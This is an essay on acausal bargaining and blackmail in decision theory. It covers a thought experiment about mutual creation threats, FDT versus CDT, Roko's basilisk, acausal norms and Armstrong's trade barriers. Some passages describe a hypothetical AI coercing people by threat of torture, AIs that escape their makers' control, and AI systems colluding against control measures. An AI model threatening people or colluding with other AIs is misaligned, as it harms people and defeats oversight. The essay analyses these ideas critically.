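The puzzles about non-existence don't weaken the neighbours' complaint, because the neighbours exist whether or not Ann switches on the machine. Each of them will be worse off by 5 if she does. They made no bargain with Bob, and he has offered them nothing. Ann could answer their complaint if the same ten people also lived in Bob's home world and would enjoy her company there at least as much as they dislike his here. Her policy would then not leave them worse off in expectation before the toss. If different people live in the two worlds, though, the ten who put up with Bob get nothing in return in either world.

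## Threats made in the same form

Bob may bother Ann's neighbours, but he does nothing to people who refuse him. If Ann would have refused him, she never exists in his home world. Dan is worse because he threatens people who would refuse him. Like Bob, he might have been born instead of Ann, with a machine that could create her, and he would have predicted what she would do with her own machine. His message is: "If I exist and you do not, I will create you to suffer, unless you would create me."

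Let the two home worlds be equally likely, and keep the values used for Bob, so that living alone is worth 100 to Ann and living with Dan is worth 70. The life Dan would give her as a punishment is worth −200. If she would create him, he leaves her uncreated in his home world. From the prior standpoint, her prospects are:

- Giving in: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 0 = 35
- Refusing, if Dan carries out the threat: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−200) = −50
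- Refusing, if Dan does not threaten people who he knows would refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

The first two lines give Ann the same sort of reason to create Dan that she had to create Bob. Someone who updates on being in her home world can ignore both men, because Dan would punish her only in a world that isn't actual. Dan's threat can therefore work only on the kind of person Bob can bargain with. If Ann accepts Bob's offer on updateless grounds, she needs a reason not to submit to Dan.

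### Telling a threat from an offer

One test for a threat is whether refusing would leave Ann worse off than if the other party had never thought of her. If Bob had never thought of her, she would have existed only in her home world, which is worth 50 from the prior standpoint. Refusing him also leaves her at 50, so his withholding creation is not a threat, however badly she wants to exist. Refusing Dan leaves her at −50 if he means what he says, and giving in leaves her at 35. Both are worse than the 50 she would have had if he had never thought of her. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* defines blackmail in much the same way, as a situation where the victim has two options, both worse for her than the "default", and one of them suits the blackmailer.

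The post then questions why the default should matter, since it is no longer available once somebody has made a demand. Perhaps "blackmail" is just the feeling we get when our instincts are against cooperating. People also disagree about what the default is. One commenter imagines a man who will pull a drowning child out of a pond for $1,000. He is selling a service if we would otherwise expect him to walk past, but extorting money if we would expect him to help. When firefighters go on strike, the union and the city can each accuse the other of endangering the public.

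A better default is what the other party would do if he thought his target would never respond to incentives. Suppose two neighbours play loud music and each will turn it down for $10. One likes his music loud, while the other turned it up in the hope of being paid. Paying has the same result with either neighbour, and so does refusing, but only the second would have kept his music down if he had expected no money.

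By this standard, some versions of Bob make threats. Suppose he enjoys company and would have created Ann whatever she did, but then decides to create her only if she would create him. Without his demand, she could have expected 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85. With it, she can expect 70 if she agrees and 50 if she refuses. The original Bob loses 30 by creating her and would not have done it for nothing, so he is making an offer.

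### What Dan gains by punishing

Suppose that making Ann suffer would lower the value of Dan's life by 30, as much as putting up with her company would. He would make her suffer in his home world, where he already exists and gains nothing from her suffering. He could benefit only in Ann's home world, where she might create him out of fear. The threat therefore makes sense only if it affects what he can predict she will do.

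The table shows what each policy is worth to both of them before the toss. "Gives in" means Ann would create Dan if he punishes refusers, but not otherwise.

| | Dan punishes refusers | Dan leaves refusers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives in | Ann 35, Dan 85 | Ann 50, Dan 50 |
| Ann refuses | Ann −50, Dan 35 | Ann 50, Dan 50 |

Dan gains 35 if the threat works and loses 15 if it fails, so he needs more than a 30% chance of success. If he can see that Ann would refuse in any case, he is better off leaving her alone.

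Stubbornness wouldn't work on Bob, because he saves 30 by not creating a woman who would have refused him. He has this reason to withhold creation whether or not doing so influences her. Ann can therefore consistently accept Bob's terms and refuse Dan's.

The table has two stable outcomes. If Ann refuses and Dan leaves her alone, neither can gain by changing policy. The same is true if Dan punishes refusers and Ann gives in, since she prefers 35 to −50 and he prefers 85 to 50. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, an article about the best-known threat of this kind, recommends credibly committing never to give in to blackmail. It adds that nobody has yet formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, or shown whether theories such as UDT would ever give in.

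### Threateners whom refusal does not stop

Dan might commit first. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an ordinary extortionist can show that he is serious by carrying out part of his threat, and a target can announce publicly that she will never pay, so that paying would damage her credibility. Dan and Ann can't send each other such signals. Neither of their worlds comes before the other in time, so "first" can only mean that one of them settled on a policy without considering how the other would respond. If Dan did so, refusing is worth −50 to Ann, and from the prior standpoint she should give in.

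Never giving in is therefore the better policy only if such people are rare. Suppose a fraction x of the possible Dans would punish refusers regardless, while the rest would leave them alone. Refusing is then worth 50 − 100x, which is more than 35 only if x is below 0.15.

Yudkowsky thinks that sensible agents would not reward a race to commit first. The Alignment Forum article quotes his example of a game in which two people divide $10 and both get nothing if they can't agree. He regards $5 each as fair. If the other player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand brings in slightly less than $5 on average. Ann could likewise adopt a policy of giving in to Dan with a probability just under 0.3. Dan would still gain nothing by threatening her, but if he had committed himself anyway, she could expect about −24.5 instead of −50.

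Bad prediction makes refusal less useful too, since Dan may mistake Ann for someone who would give in and threaten her. But if he also can't tell whom to punish, giving in won't protect her either. Suppose he threatens everybody. Giving in lowers Ann's expected payoff by 15 in her home world and raises it by 1 in Dan's world for each percentage point it takes off her chance of punishment there, so she should give in if it lowers that chance by more than 15 points. If Dan is equally likely to misjudge those who give in and those who refuse, he has to be right only 57.5% of the time, whereas Bob had to be right 71.4% of the time. Dan can also make up for poor prediction by threatening something worse. With a punishment of −2,000, an accuracy of just over 50.75% is enough. Bob can't do this, because he can't offer Ann more than a life is worth to her.

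Finally, Dan might enjoy punishing people. If he would have made Ann suffer purely for pleasure, but would give this up in return for being created, her default is −50. Refusing leaves her there and giving in raises her to 35, so by the revised test he is making an offer. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* pointed out that this gives calculating people a motive to turn themselves into sadists, so that their threats will look like offers. The commenter answered that such people would not have changed themselves if they had expected their targets to ignore incentives. Ann can use this answer only if she knows how Dan came to be cruel, and she has little evidence of that because he was never born.

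### The blackmailer who asks for a dollar

Schwarz thinks a policy of refusing blackmail can lead to absurd choices. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter later blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse seldom receive such demands, but Schwarz finds this irrelevant because she has already been blackmailed and can't change that by refusing.

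Heighn defends refusal in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 1* by comparing expected losses. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer makes a mistake only once in a googol (10^100) cases. Someone who would pay is then almost certain to lose $1, while someone who would refuse can expect to lose almost nothing.

With these losses, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer approaches fewer than about one refuser in a million. If he approached one in a hundred, refusers would lose $10,000 on average, and FDT would recommend paying as well. Schwarz's objection therefore applies to FDT only if the blackmailer avoids refusers far more reliably than any real one would.

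The pseudonymous dxu, another defender of FDT, replies in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)* that Schwarz makes the tempting but false assumption that it doesn't matter how a person came to be in her situation. According to dxu, the person deciding whether to pay might be only a hypothetical victim the blackmailer is considering, and her decision largely determines whether she is real or hypothetical. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

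Even if we take dxu's suggestion literally, it doesn't help much. Suppose the victim might be a conscious simulation that the blackmailer is running to make his prediction. Refusing saves the real victim $1 if she is the simulation, but ruins her if she isn't. A follower of CDT would refuse only if she were more than 99.9999% confident that she was the simulation.

In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid gives the same answer as in the case of the severed legs, that being the best kind of agent differs from acting rationally. Parfit separated the two with a case based on the economist Thomas Schelling's work. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so threats can't influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by shooting. Parfit considered it rational to take the drug,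 even though the man's behaviour afterwards is irrational.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as stuck and suggests that FDT and its relatives are really theories about commitment. This reading may suit the blackmail victim, who could have committed years ago to never paying, but it is less helpful to Ann because she could not have committed to anything before the coin landed.

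Schwarz would make people resistant to blackmail by giving them pride. Someone with enough pride may prefer exposing the blackmailer to paying, even at great personal loss, and CDT will then advise her to refuse. Without such pride, a follower of CDT pays an ordinary blackmailer because refusing would ruin her. She doesn't need pride to resist threats from another world, such as Dan's threat to Ann, because nothing bad happens to Ann in her home world if she refuses.

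### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a possible threat from a future AI. If people eventually build an extremely powerful AI that wants what humanity would want on reflection, it would wish they had built it sooner, since it could then have prevented more harm. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more. He thought the AI would especially target those who had considered the argument, since they were better able to predict what the AI would do. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it was supposed to put people in danger.

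Like Dan, the basilisk threatens people for not helping to create it, but it and its targets are not in a mutual creation deal. They belong to the same world, and the targets come first. The AI doesn't offer to create anyone who would otherwise not exist. It also has no home world, because it exists only if people build it, whereas Dan will be able to punish Ann in his home world whatever she does in hers. If everybody refused to build the AI, nothing could carry out the threat, but one person's refusal can't prevent others from building it.

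Roko's argument fails for several reasons:

- Once the AI exists, punishing people can't make them have built it sooner. The punishment uses up resources and achieves nothing. If the AI follows CDT, that is the end of the matter.
- An AI that follows something like FDT might still carry out the threat if people had modelled it accurately, because its policy would then have influenced them. But they would have to know in detail how it decides, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough, himself included.
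- Without such knowledge, people can't tell a sincere threat from a bluff. The AI would do best if they believed the threat and it never carried it out.
- People can adopt a policy of ignoring such threats, and the AI then has no reason to make them. Yudkowsky said at the time that the obvious solution was to accept all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail.

Other possible AIs might also punish people for the opposite choice, just as Anti-Bob's offer competes with Bob's. Yudkowsky also rejected Roko's premise, because an AI with humane values would not torture people.

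*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko meant his argument as a reason not to build such an AI, although many people believe he was trying to raise money for AI research. When someone remarked that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the research institute instead of donations, Roko said he was on the side of the mob. Most LessWrong users rejected his reasoning, but Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which led outsiders to assume the site took the threat seriously. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that some other version of the argument might work.

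### Norms instead of bargains

Critch, who proved that FairBots with limited searches can cooperate, argued in 2023 that people who think about acausal trade pay too much attention to bargains between pairs of agents. He had heard that the subject had harmed some people's mental health, and blamed dwelling on the worst possible trading partners.

Critch thinks a civilisation that wants something from distant agents would do better to produce things that many agents value, since they might all reward it, than to look for one partner and work out what that partner wants. It could also help decide which trades are acceptable, for example by refusing to take part in certain kinds. Critch calls the result "acausal normalcy". Agents who have no contact with each other can still reason about which rules agents like themselves would generally accept, and he thinks moral philosophers have long been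 doing roughly this.

He expects many of the shared rules to protect boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden or a national border. He proposes, for example, that distant civilisations should get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. This rule doesn't cover Dan's threat, because he would make Ann suffer in his own world and put nothing in hers. But it might count against her deal with Bob, since she consents to having him in her world but her neighbours don't.

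A general norm against giving in to threats would help Ann because Dan could assume that she would refuse, like almost everyone else, without having to predict her in particular. The norm would not stop a Dan who enjoys punishing people or who has already committed himself.

Wei Dai, commenting on Critch's argument, saw no reason to expect norms at all. Each civilisation might instead work out exactly what it values, and then they could all merge their aims into one. Critch replied that merging requires rules of its own. For instance, the parties have to decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and how to protect themselves from anyone who has deliberately exaggerated what they want. Critch's reply shows that the civilisations would need some rules, but not that those rules would resemble ordinary human decency.

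Dai also suspected that most of the parties would be AIs that had escaped their makers' control, which would make it even harder to guess what they would agree on. Critch himself doubts that AI systems would automatically discover the norms and obey them. Another reader of the same argument thought that agents would lose interest in cooperating as they became more powerful, although even the most powerful might worry about meeting something stronger. This would weaken the hope that norms will restrain threats, because powerful agents are also the best able to make them.

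### Agents built to decline

Instead of relying on norms, a designer could build agents that ignore acausal bargains. Armstrong wanted to do this because some of his ideas for controlling AI systems depend on the systems not cooperating with each other. In *Acausal trade barriers*, he proposes changing what an agent values.

He imagines two AIs in separate places, Clippy, which values paperclips, and Stapley, which values staples. Each can make either one item that it values or ten that the other values. They reason identically, so if nobody interferes, each makes ten items for the other and both score 10. Armstrong then subtracts from Clippy's score the number of paperclips that could be expected if Clippy had never been switched on, and does the same for Stapley. Each AI is almost certain to be switched on, and neither can tell whether the other has been. The scores become:

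- Both cooperate: 10 − 10 = 0, because Stapley would have made the ten paperclips even if Clippy had never been switched on
- Both make their own item: 1 − 0 = 1, because without Clippy there would have been no paperclips

Both AIs therefore stop trading. The change should also protect them from threats. If Stapley destroyed distant paperclips because it predicted that Clippy would refuse a demand, it would destroy them whether or not Clippy was switched on, so the loss would cancel out.

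Applying this to Ann takes care, because her birth, which corresponds to being switched on, was only as likely as a coin landing heads. If Dan punishes her for refusing, her original score is −50. Subtracting the −200 she gets when she isn't born in her home world raises this to 150, so she would *want* him to punish her. A commenter wondered whether Armstrong had left out a probability, and one seems to be needed here. If we subtract only half of the −200, to reflect the chance of tails, she scores 50 for refusing Dan and 35 for giving in. But she now also scores 35 for creating Bob and 50 for refusing him. The change protects her from Dan by making her value only what happens in her home world, so she loses a deal that had been worth 20 to her.

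Other commenters worried that an AI that values its own contribution might replace everyone else who makes paperclips with parts of itself, and that it might keep trading with agents that can check whether it exists. Armstrong (2019), in *“Fully” acausal trade*, adds that his method works with an agent in another universe but fails with one in the next room, because the two agents will interact after they decide. This limit doesn't affect Ann, because if she switches on her machine, the Bob she lives with will not be the one whose choice would have decided whether she existed in his world.

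One participant in the discussion hoped that designers might be able to block some acausal trades while allowing others. Ann would need something like that to deal with Bob but not with Dan. Armstrong's subtraction can't separate the two cases, because it removes whatever happens in the other man's home world, whether a life worth 70 or a punishment of −200.
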